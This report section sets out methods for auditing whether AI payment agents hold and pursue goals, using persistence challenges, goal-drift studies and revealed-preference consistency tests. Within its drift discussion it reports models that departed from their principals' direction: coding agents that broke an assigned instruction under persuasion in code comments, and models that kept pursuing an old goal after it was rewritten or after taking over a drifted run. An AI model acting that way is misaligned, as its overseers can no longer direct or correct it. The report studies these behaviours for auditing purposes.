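In one test of goal-directedness, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so the model needed to measure each block several times. With four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the best two averages 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67.

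To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill by itself, for example by asking the model only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those errors would do on the whole task if it applied every skill in full. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

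Most of the models scored below 1, which represents full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

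The ranking of models was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable trait of the model. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, but newer models may use their abilities more consistently. Some of the shortfall may come from competing goals, since developers often train models to keep their answers short. For an audit, the method is more useful than the scores. If System C fails to pay an invoice after a week's delay, the auditor should check whether it can make the same payment without the delay.

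### Distractions and mistaken beliefs

Changing features of a task that are irrelevant to its goal can show whether the goal is guiding behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a marked square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. But none of the researchers' measures changed significantly when they reflected, rotated or transposed a grid, or swapped its start and finish, which leaves the difficulty the same. An auditor of a payment product could similarly rename the suppliers and shuffle the invoices.

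The model was less robust to objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the finish in every run. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Around half of all random moves in an open grid would also bring the model nearer to the key, so the 75% figure overstates the key's influence. The effect was clearer in grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

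The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activations. The better type of probe identified the contents of about 70% of grid squares and approximately located the model and its target. On average across grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the grid the probe recovered. Many apparent lapses may therefore come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lost goal.

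This evidence is suggestive at best. The recovered grids were blurry, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the recovered one. The model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered activations at a single layer, only when they altered all the layers at once. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Most auditors also won't have access to a product's activations.

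### Goal drift over long runs

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. The newest evidence suggests current systems seldom drift within a single long task. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 3D browser games from an empty folder, a task that typically took 2.6 to 7.9 hours. A language model then reviewed a sample of operations from each quarter of a run and judged that 96–100% of them still served the task, depending on the agent. Kimi K3 had the lowest figure, mostly because it broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan.

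The agents departed from their own plans. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, although every sampled operation still served the goal. The unplanned work typically came from additions to the task that were approved after the agent wrote its plan. An auditor should therefore judge a long run against the current goal rather than the first plan. There is no settled way to do this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the line between acceptable adaptation and drift as an open problem and notes that current testing has no criterion for goal drift.

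A long run isn't in itself evidence that a goal persists, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Auditors should also report the worst runs as well as the average, which can mislead. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with how full the model's context was.

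Some products store their plans outside the model. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) removed this store from a game-playing agent, and the share of steps on which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0% to 100%. The measure partly guarantees this result, because it compares the agent's actions with a plan the agent could no longer see. The experiment also included only three runs of each version on one game, and the agent never completed a level. Removing one store at a time is still a good way to find out where a product keeps its goal.

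*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The models had to maximise profit while messages urged them to favour the environment. Drift was roughly the share of the budget that a model invested against its assigned goal. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven newer models hardly did. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several kept investing against the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task. This matters for products that save notes, since a vendor may upgrade the model but keep notes that a weaker one wrote.

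Drift can also lead towards a different goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which coding agents had to follow an instruction through 12 tasks despite arguments against it in the code comments. One instruction told them to skip a security check to save time. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking that instruction in all ten runs, though two other models rarely did. Across the experiments, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were more likely to break instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that protected them. A product that behaves like this fails to keep its documented goal, but it hardly behaves like a fixed script. The auditor should check whether another goal explains the failures before concluding that the product has no goal.

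### A protocol for testing persistence

Before testing, the auditor writes down the goal as an outcome, the acceptable ways of reaching it, and the number of runs the product must pass. Each run starts from a fresh test copy with no saved notes. The auditor can advance the copy's clock so that weeks pass in minutes, but should fill the simulated days with ordinary invoices, because drift from the goal may depend on how much the model has read since receiving it.

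The protocol has five challenges:

- **Block the usual route.** This is the adaptation test again, with a lasting obstacle and another route left open.
- **Interrupt and restart.** The auditor stops the software halfway through its work and starts it again. It should finish the work without repeating any of it.
- **Undo progress.** Everitt and colleagues did this by letting a tower fall down while a model was building it, then seeing whether the model rebuilt it. A bank could similarly reverse a payment that had gone through.
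- **Offer a distraction.** As with the useless key, this should look like something to complete but contribute nothing to the goal.
- **Let days pass.** The right action should become possible only later, with nothing to prompt it at the time except what the product has kept.

The table shows the results of applying the protocol to the three constructed systems, with a threshold of 15 passes out of 20. All the numbers are invented, and the first row repeats the adaptation results.

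| Challenge | What counts as a pass | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main channel confirms payments, then returns the money | Uses the backup channel | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| The software stops halfway through the day and restarts | Pays every invoice exactly once | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| The bank reverses a completed payment, and the ledger records this | Pays again, once | 0 | 0 | 14 |
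| The ledger contains an unfinished checklist for tidying old addresses | Pays everything due and leaves the checklist alone | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| A supplier asks for payment in five working days, when its new account opens | Pays after the account opens and before the due date | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Systems A and B get perfect results on the restart and the distraction. After a restart, their code checks the ledger and carries on, and the checklist can't distract them because they have no way of working on it. A rigid script passes whenever persistence means doing the same thing as before, so most of the evidence for a retained goal comes from the other three challenges, where persistence requires a change in behavior and a rigid script fails.

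Neither script rechecks an invoice after paying it, so neither detects the reversal. When the supplier asks for a delay, System A pays the old account immediately. System B does the same if its model labels the invoice "ordinary". If the model labels it "dispute", the case goes to the clerk. That may be the best result for the company, but the clerk is outside the system boundary, so the auditor should record a handover, not persistence.

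System C misses the threshold on the reversed payment by one run. It passed 14 of 20 runs, so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, and the auditor should run more tests before deciding.

Everitt and colleagues' correction helps interpret the delayed payment. Suppose System C makes the same payment in 19 of 20 runs when the new account is already open. Random tool calls would almost never complete the payment, so *R*₀ is about zero and System C's goal-directedness is 15 / 19 = 0.79. Most of its failures in the delayed runs therefore come from the delay.

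The auditor can then delete System C's notes during the wait, as in the adaptation test. If passes fall from 15 to 6, Fisher's test gives *p* ≈ 0.01, which is good evidence that the system uses the notes to continue the task from one day to the next. In the six successful runs, the model may have found the supplier's email again. The goal isn't in the notes, because the orchestration code gives it to the model every morning. The notes and the code are both inside the system boundary, so the goal counts as the system's own, but the auditor should record where it is stored in the finding.

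### Telling a retry loop from a retained goal

If the vendor added a loop to System A that retried a failed payment every morning until it succeeded, the system would look persistent however long an auditor watched it. Language models can also look persistent by accident. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating a measurement, so they couldn't tell deliberate effort from habit by counting measurements.

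One way to tell the difference is to make retrying useless while leaving another route open, as in the first challenge. A loop repeats the same attempt, usually at regular intervals, regardless of the last result. A system that has kept its goal should eventually try something else.

Another test is to remove the reason for continuing. While the product is waiting, the clerk could pay the invoice by hand or the supplier could cancel it. A crude loop would pay anyway, so failing to stop is strong evidence against a goal. Stopping at the right time is only weak evidence for one, because a better loop would first check whether the invoice was still open.

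The auditor can also change the goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the instructions to make the goal reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. They were persistent, but they were continuing a pattern and ignoring their new goal.

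For the invoice systems, the auditor could replace "at the lowest total cost" with "paying the smallest suppliers first" on a day when invoices exceed the daily limit. System C reads its goal, so its choices should change. The change should have no effect on Systems A and B, whose goal appears only in the documentation. A script with a payment-order setting would also pass this test, so the auditor should choose a change that no existing setting covers.

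### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure a system's goal-directedness. In their view, a score describes how well the system fits the model an observer has chosen for it, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern goals that are out of reach. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse searching hard looks the same as one wandering about. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives both a score of zero. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that their score measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' adjustment for ability could help in theory, but if the best possible result is no better than a random one, that formula divides zero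 by zero. The protocol avoids these problems by testing only with goals that the product can reach, so it always leaves another route open.

Identifying a product's exact goal is harder than showing that the goal persists. A payment product's goal might be to pay suppliers, empty its queue or avoid complaints. A test can tell any two of these apart, for instance by letting the product close an invoice without paying it. Some finer distinction will always remain untested, but the audit only has to distinguish the vendor's documented goal from alternatives that would matter to the customer. Whether the product's choices fit any stable set of preferences is a separate question, which economists study through revealed preference.

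The objection about several agents is that when two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, so the causal graph contains a cycle and the usual calculation no longer works. Game theory offers substitutes, but they require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. System C has this problem whenever it negotiates with a supplier whose software is also an agent. The auditor can remove the cycle by giving the supplier fixed replies in a test copy, but the result then applies only to suppliers who reply that way.

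Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, because those probes use a large model's activations during a task rather than its raw weights. The result does support the broader claim that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms.

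They are open to using these scores as heuristics, provided researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. The persistence protocol comes close to that. Two auditors who agree on the goal, the obstacles and the threshold can reproduce each other's results, though an auditor who described the system differently might reach another finding. This reproducibility is enough to check a vendor's claim about a documented goal.

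### Limits on inferring goals from behaviour

An observer with complete records may still be unable to predict what an agent will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this even when the agent always does what it believes is best, its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the familiar environment, and the observer knows how each action turns out there.

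In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure affects the outcome. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different internal models of the world fit all the existing records, so the records can't be used to determine which one the system has learned. Yet the two models lead to opposite treatments for the new patients.

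Their first theorem states exactly when the records do rule out an action. In the simplest case, suppose someone forces a condition *z* on the environment and the agent has no other information. The observer can be sure that the agent won't choose action *b* only if some other action *a* satisfies

*P*_a(*z* and success) + *P*_b(*z* and failure) > 1.

The first term is the share of all cases with action *a* in which *z* occurs and the action succeeds, and the second is the share of all cases with action *b* in which *z* occurs and the action fails. In the medical example, the sum is 0.6 for one treatment and 0.2 for the other, so the observer can't rule out either.

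Neither term can exceed the frequency of *z*, so the records can be conclusive only if the condition was already common. If the main payment channel fails in 1% of cases, the sum is at most 0.02. Years of flawless logs therefore couldn't prove that a product would stop using the channel if it failed permanently. If the channel failed in 80% of cases and only the backup worked then, the sum would be 1.6, and the observer could rule out use of the main channel. Another theorem shows that when the agent knows something has changed but nobody has specified how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action.

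These are limits on what an observer can prove. An auditor who assumes that simple explanations are more likely can conclude more, but the finding then depends on that assumption. Testing the product in several environments also narrows the possibilities, as Bellot and colleagues show. Each challenge in the protocol therefore adds information that ordinary logs lack.

The theorems assume that the observer knows what the agent values. If the agent pursues a hidden proxy, something that tends to accompany the documented goal, its past behaviour guarantees nothing about how it will act in new conditions unless the observer also knows how closely the proxy and the goal are related. For example, a payment product that had learned to empty its queue would pay suppliers reliably as long as payment was the only way to empty it.

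## Testing for consistent preferences, as economists do

The persistence tests require the auditor to write down a goal first. Economists have a test that doesn't need one. They record what a chooser buys as prices change, then check whether any stable set of preferences could explain all the purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this method, called revealed preference, to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938. This matters for agency because a product without stable preferences can hardly be keeping a goal.

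### When choices contradict each other

Suppose the company in the constructed invoice example gives System C £10 a day to spend on two services, one that delivers payments within minutes and one that screens them for fraud. Both charge by the unit, which is £1,000 of payments. There are always more payments to deliver and screen than £10 will cover, so more of either service is better. On Monday, delivery costs £1 a unit and screening costs £2. On Tuesday, the prices swap.

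| Bundle | Cost at Monday's prices (1, 2) | Cost at Tuesday's prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units of delivery, 4 of screening | £10 (System C buys this) | £8 |
| 4 units of delivery, 2 of screening | £8 | £10 (System C buys this) |

On Monday, System C could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had £2 left for more of either service. Its choice therefore reveals that it prefers Monday's bundle. Its choice on Tuesday reveals the opposite preference, so no fixed ranking of the bundles can explain both choices.

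A system can also contradict itself over a longer chain of choices, preferring one bundle to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Let *x*_t be the bundle chosen at prices *p*_t. It is revealed preferred to another chosen bundle *x*_s if *x*_s would have cost no more at those prices, and strictly revealed preferred if *x*_s would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of these preferences that contains at least one strict preference.

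Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function accounts for all of them (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Hal Varian turned this result into a practical test in 1982. The function has to be increasing, meaning that more is better, because a chooser indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradiction.

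The proof constructs the utility function. It looks for a utility level *u*_t for each chosen bundle, and a positive number λ_t for the value of an extra pound at the time, such that for every pair of choices

*u*_s ≤ *u*_t + λ_t · *p*_t · (*x*_s − *x*_t).

For System C, these inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. An auditor can check the inequalities with a linear program or search for cycles directly. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the search takes on the order of *N*³ steps for *N* choices, so any audit can run it easily.

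A single inconsistent choice can violate the axiom, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction *e*, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear if a bundle counts as affordable only when it costs no more than *e* times the budget. System C's rejected bundles each cost 80% of the budget, so its index is 0.8. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) interprets the gap between the index and 1 as the share of the budget that the chooser wastes, which is 20% for System C. Varian analysed the purchases of 38 hospital patients who earned and spent tokens over seven weeks. Nine violated GARP, and the lowest index was 0.81. The customary pass mark is 0.95, which Varian seems to have chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

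### How often noise passes

A pass means little if a system that chooses at random would usually pass too. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) measures a test's power as the chance that a random chooser fails it. The random chooser always spends its whole budget, and every way of dividing the money is equally likely.

With System C's two budgets, the test's power is only 1 in 9. Monday's bundle can contain anything from 0 to 10 units of delivery. It would cost less than £10 on Tuesday only if it contained fewer than 3⅓ units, which happens a third of the time when choices are random. By symmetry, Tuesday's bundle would have cost less than £10 on Monday a third of the time. The choices contradict each other only if both bundles would have been cheaper on the other day. The probability of that is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, so random choices pass the test 89% of the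 time.

Adding budgets gives the test more power to detect random choice. If the auditor runs twenty such pairs, each with a different two services, a random chooser passes them all with probability (8/9)²⁰, or about 9%. Power rises faster if the auditor can compare choices across pairs. Suppose System C faces the same two price lists twenty times each. A random chooser passes only if, under at least one of the lists, it never picks from the one-third of bundles that can cause a contradiction. The probability of this is 2 × (2/3)²⁰ − (2/3)⁴⁰, or about 0.06%. *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) gives simple formulas for the least power that a set of budgets can have.

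The placement of the budgets matters as well as their number. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that if one budget is larger than another at every point, no choices can violate GARP. Budgets that cross only where the chooser never buys are almost as uninformative. They suggest creating artificial subjects by mixing the choices of different real subjects, then counting how many of the artificial subjects violate GARP. In one of their examples, a random chooser fails about 12% of the time, but the artificial subjects fail 25% of the time or never, depending on where the real subjects' choices lie.

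The usual pass mark also makes it easier for random choosers to pass. Andreoni and colleagues calculated how random choosers would have done in two published experiments, one on sharing money and one on gambling. In the sharing experiment, 25% of them satisfied GARP exactly, but 41% scored at least 0.95. In the gambling experiment, the figures were 9% and 20%. The random choosers' average index was 0.88 for sharing and 0.82 for gambling, so a score above 0.8 isn't impressive in itself. An auditor should report a product's index next to the scores of random choosers on the same budgets.

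Adding more goods makes the test easier to pass by chance. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, with a fixed number of budgets, the share of random choosers that pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Random choosers tend to spread their spending thinly over many goods, but they contradict themselves only if they concentrate it on the goods that happen to be cheap under another budget. In simulations with prices as varied as those in grocery data, more than 90% of random choosers passed a test with ten budgets and nine goods. Even with fifty budgets, 95% passed once there were 20 goods.

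Random choosers often pass a consistency test when there are many goods. This is a problem for payment products, because dividing a day's money among thirty invoices is a choice among thirty goods. Grouping the goods helps the test catch more random choosers. With 24 goods and ten budgets, nearly every random chooser passed, but at most 7% did when Crawford and Tian also required consistent choices within each of six groups of four. The stricter test can fail a consistent system if its preferences within one group depend on what it buys from another.

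### Why a consistent system may not be an agent

A script that always spends half its budget on each service passes the test. At Monday's prices it buys 5 units of delivery and 2.5 of screening, and at Tuesday's it buys 2.5 and 5. On each day, this choice maximises the number of units of delivery multiplied by the number of units of screening. Afriat's index is therefore 1, a perfect score, however many budgets the auditor tries, even though the script's rule is one line of code. A script that spends everything on the cheaper service also passes, because it maximises the total number of units.

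If developers added either rule to System A or System B, that system would therefore score at least as well as System C. The test also can't show that a system adapts, even though a price change alters what an action costs. When the price of delivery doubles, the half-and-half script still follows the same rule and buys less delivery only because £5 now buys half as much.

Noise can look responsive to prices too. Becker's point that demand can fall when a price rises even if nobody is maximising comes from his 1962 work on consumers who choose at random from what they can afford. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short derivation. If a consumer with income *I* spends a random share α of it on a good with price *p*, the average quantity is

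(average of α) × *I* / *p*,

which falls as *p* rises. If every share is equally likely, the average of α is one half, so the random consumer's average purchases are the same as the half-and-half script's. Becker concluded, in a passage quoted by the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, that the main evidence for treating households as rational can "equally well" justify treating them as irrational.

An auditor who averages a stochastic pipeline's choices can mistake randomness for consistent preferences. If the auditor runs a random chooser a hundred times at each set of prices, the average bundles will be close to (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 5), which satisfy GARP. The auditor should therefore test only the individual choices, never their averages.

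Good results for the whole system don't establish agency either. In Gode and Sunder (1993), *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, programs that submitted random bids and offers replaced human traders in a market. When the rules stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the market achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder attributed this mostly to the structure of the auction, not to the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* disputes this, arguing that these traders are more rational than they seem because a ban on losses means every trade they make leaves them better off.

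For an audit, it doesn't matter much whether the traders or the rules get the credit, because a product's rules are part of its orchestration code. System C's payment limits alone may prevent many bad outcomes. To find out how much the model contributes, the auditor can replace it with a program that picks tools at random, keep the rest of the code, and compare the results.

### What happened when economists tested language models

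Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on GPT-3.5, now several generations old. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. Depending on the version of the test, the goods were two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues repeated each version 100 times. The model's average consistency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who did the same tasks. The test had ample power to detect inconsistent choices, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

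The result depended heavily on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, without changing the budgets, the average index fell to about 0.9 for three of the four pairs of goods and to 0.698 for sharing money with a stranger. Offering eleven fixed options instead of a free choice lowered it to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less.

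GPT-3.5's consistency may have come from something simpler than preferences. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters, one for the weight on one good and one for how readily the chooser swaps that good for the other. Across the four pairs of goods, the first parameter was between 0.50 and 0.51 and the second between 0.47 and 0.52, so the model traded meat for tomatoes much as it traded its own money for a stranger's. A program that divided the points in proportion to the two exchange rates would score exactly 0.5 on both parameters. For example, if a point bought three units of one good or one unit of the other, the program would put 75 of 100 points on the first. Such a rule would explain why GPT-3.5 did worse when the prompt no longer stated the exchange rates directly, though the estimates don't prove that the model followed it.

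*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models, again with 25 budgets and 100 runs per condition. In the standard version, each model answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers. The table gives the average index for risk, then for sharing.

| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Choice of 21 options |
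|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every format, while the consistency of the two small ones depended on the format. Current models are much stronger than any of the four, so this kind of test probably reveals little about them. A low score is still informative for products that run on small, cheap models.

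Telling the models to act as people of a particular age, sex or occupation didn't significantly change their consistency. But in a separate set of bargaining and risk games, such personas changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. A vendor could therefore alter a product's preferences with a line in the prompt, and the index would stay near 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), however, cites a 2025 experiment in which assigning expert roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

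The other recent evidence that Andrews reviews is also mixed. One 2026 experiment found that language models widely violate the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, but less so when they reason for longer. Research from 2025 found that larger models mostly satisfy those axioms, while stress tests in 2026 found considerable inconsistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise says that the results of revealed-preference tests depend on the prompt, model, version and domain. It also questions whether revealed-preference theory applies to language models, because the theory assumes a single chooser with explicit budgets, and experimenters have to treat a prompt as a budget and generated text as a purchase.

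Andrews suggests that the test might be more demanding for language models in settings richer than two goods, since researchers can collect far more choices from a model than from a person. But Crawford and Tian's theorem shows that adding goods alone would make it less demanding, so an auditor who wants a harder test should keep to two goods and vary the prices, the wording and the order of the questions.

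### When an auditor should run the test

The test is most useful when a vendor's documentation doesn't specify how the product should make a trade-off. If System C's only instruction were to "balance speed and security", no choice between delivery and screening would be plainly wrong, but the auditor could still check whether the product balances speed and security the same way each time. Consistency matters to a customer who has delegated the decision, because a product with no stable balance wastes money.

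A reasonable design would give the product 25 budgets for two services, with prices drawn at random, in a test copy where it always has a use for more of both. Random prices avoid a fault that Andrews describes, in which the index can equal 1 despite a violation because a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. The services should be divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues note that even a perfectly consistent chooser may violate GARP if it can buy only whole units and has nothing divisible to spend the leftover money on.

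The auditor should also decide who bears the burden of proof. The standard test treats choices as consistent unless they contradict each other, so a design unlikely to expose contradictions favours the vendor. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, instead start from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly, which they represent by permutation, and accept approximate utility maximisation only if the data reject it. This suits an audit better, because the vendor is the one claiming that the product makes decisions.

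A failure is easier to interpret if the auditor repeats the test with the same budgets but states the prices another way. If the product is consistent in one format and not in the other, it probably has trouble with the arithmetic. If it does no better than a random chooser in either format, the auditor has good evidence that it has no stable preferences between those two services. It might still pursue a goal unrelated to either service, such as emptying its queue.

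The test isn't worth running for many products. Systems A and B have no allowance to divide, so there is nothing to observe. If the source code contains a spending rule, reading it is quicker and more informative than inferring it from purchases. Ordinary logs are rarely a good substitute for an experiment, because prices may hardly have changed and the budget lines may never have crossed.

The test is also a poor choice when the documented goal already determines the right answer. System C's actual goal includes paying at the lowest total cost. Suppose each unit of delivery saves £3 in late fees and each unit of screening prevents £2 of fraud. The best plan is to spend everything on delivery on Monday and everything on screening on Tuesday, which saves £30 + £20 = £50. The half-and-half script has a perfect index but saves only £20 + £17.50 = £37.50, or 75% of the maximum.

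When the goal is known, the auditor can score the product against it directly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) does this for agents that pay for each tool call. An agent that gives the right answer at a total cost of *C* scores *R* − λ*C*, where *R* is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight on cost. A wrong answer scores −λ*C*, and exceeding the budget scores minus infinity. To do well, an agent has to pay for better tools only when cheap ones aren't good enough, and stop when no tool would help. A script that called the same tools every time could be perfectly consistent and still lose points on every task that needed fewer or better tools.

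## Combining the tests into an audit finding

A company that commissions an audit wants one finding, but the tests produce several results. The company may also need the finding to use the wording of a law, a technical standard or a contract. None of these defines an agent by the four properties the tests use, so the auditor first has to work out which results are relevant to each part of the wording.

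### Definitions an auditor may have to apply

The European Union's AI Act does not define an AI agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents, although the Commission calls its thinking on the subject preliminary. An auditor working under EU law therefore starts with the definition of an AI system. The Act defines this as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may show "adaptiveness after deployment", and, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings.

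The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define these phrases broadly enough to cover systems that are not agents. A system is autonomous if it has some independence from human involvement. It can qualify even if a person supplies every input by hand, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. Adaptiveness, meaning self-learning that changes the system's behaviour during use, is optional. An objective can be as modest as accurately answering questions about a set of documents.

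The inference condition excludes most ordinary software. The guidelines leave out programs that follow only rules written by people, such as a database filter. They are less clear about planners. They list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches ahead without learning from data. Systems A, B and C all contain a trained language model, so all three probably count as AI systems, and the definition can't distinguish the pipeline from the agent. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

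Under transparency guidelines issued in July 2026 (European Commission, 2026), an agent that can interact with people while it carries out a task must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The underlying rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and depends on contact with people, not on what chooses the next step. System C writes to suppliers, so the rule would probably cover it. System B is a harder case, because fixed scripts send its emails but a language model picks the script.

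Other bodies define agents directly. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 describes an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the framework's working definition, which states that there is no consensus, but that agents usually have some degree of "independent planning and action taking" over several steps towards a goal set by a user.

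*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a February 2026 OECD publication that sorts agentic systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. The paper also reports the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that agentic systems fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks, and can reason, plan and coordinate actions as conditions change.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) gives a global bank's definition. It requires a system to autonomously plan and carry out a sequence of actions, and those actions must invoke other systems and change their state.

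The table matches the main phrases to the tests.

| Phrase | Origin | Test that bears on it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying levels of autonomy | AI Act | None; the auditor reads the approval settings | What chooses the next step |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | AI Act | Changed consequences, with saved notes kept or deleted | Whether saved notes count as self-learning |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | AI Act | Goal scores and persistence | How demanding an objective has to be |
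| Infers how to generate outputs | AI Act | None; the auditor checks how developers built each component | Where planners belong |
| Senses and responds | ISO/IEC 22989 | Replay with a changed observation | Whether a script produced the response |
| Acts to achieve goals | ISO/IEC 22989 | Adaptation and persistence | Which of several similar goals it pursues |
| Independent planning over several steps | Singapore | Code inspection, then logs | Whether it plans ahead or decides step by step |
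| Formulates a sequence of actions | The bank | Code inspection, then logs | How much the prompt dictates |
| Changes the state of other systems | The bank | None; the auditor reads the tool permissions | – |
| Reasons and coordinates | EDPS | None | What would count as either |
| Domain and scale of impact | OECD | None | – |

Testing a stochastic pipeline for adaptiveness needs particular care. The European Commission explains that an adapted system may give different results for the same input, but System A can do that from one minute to the next without learning anything. The auditor would have to run the same set of invoices many times when the product is new, repeat the runs after some weeks of use, and check whether the spread of results has shifted by more than chance would explain.

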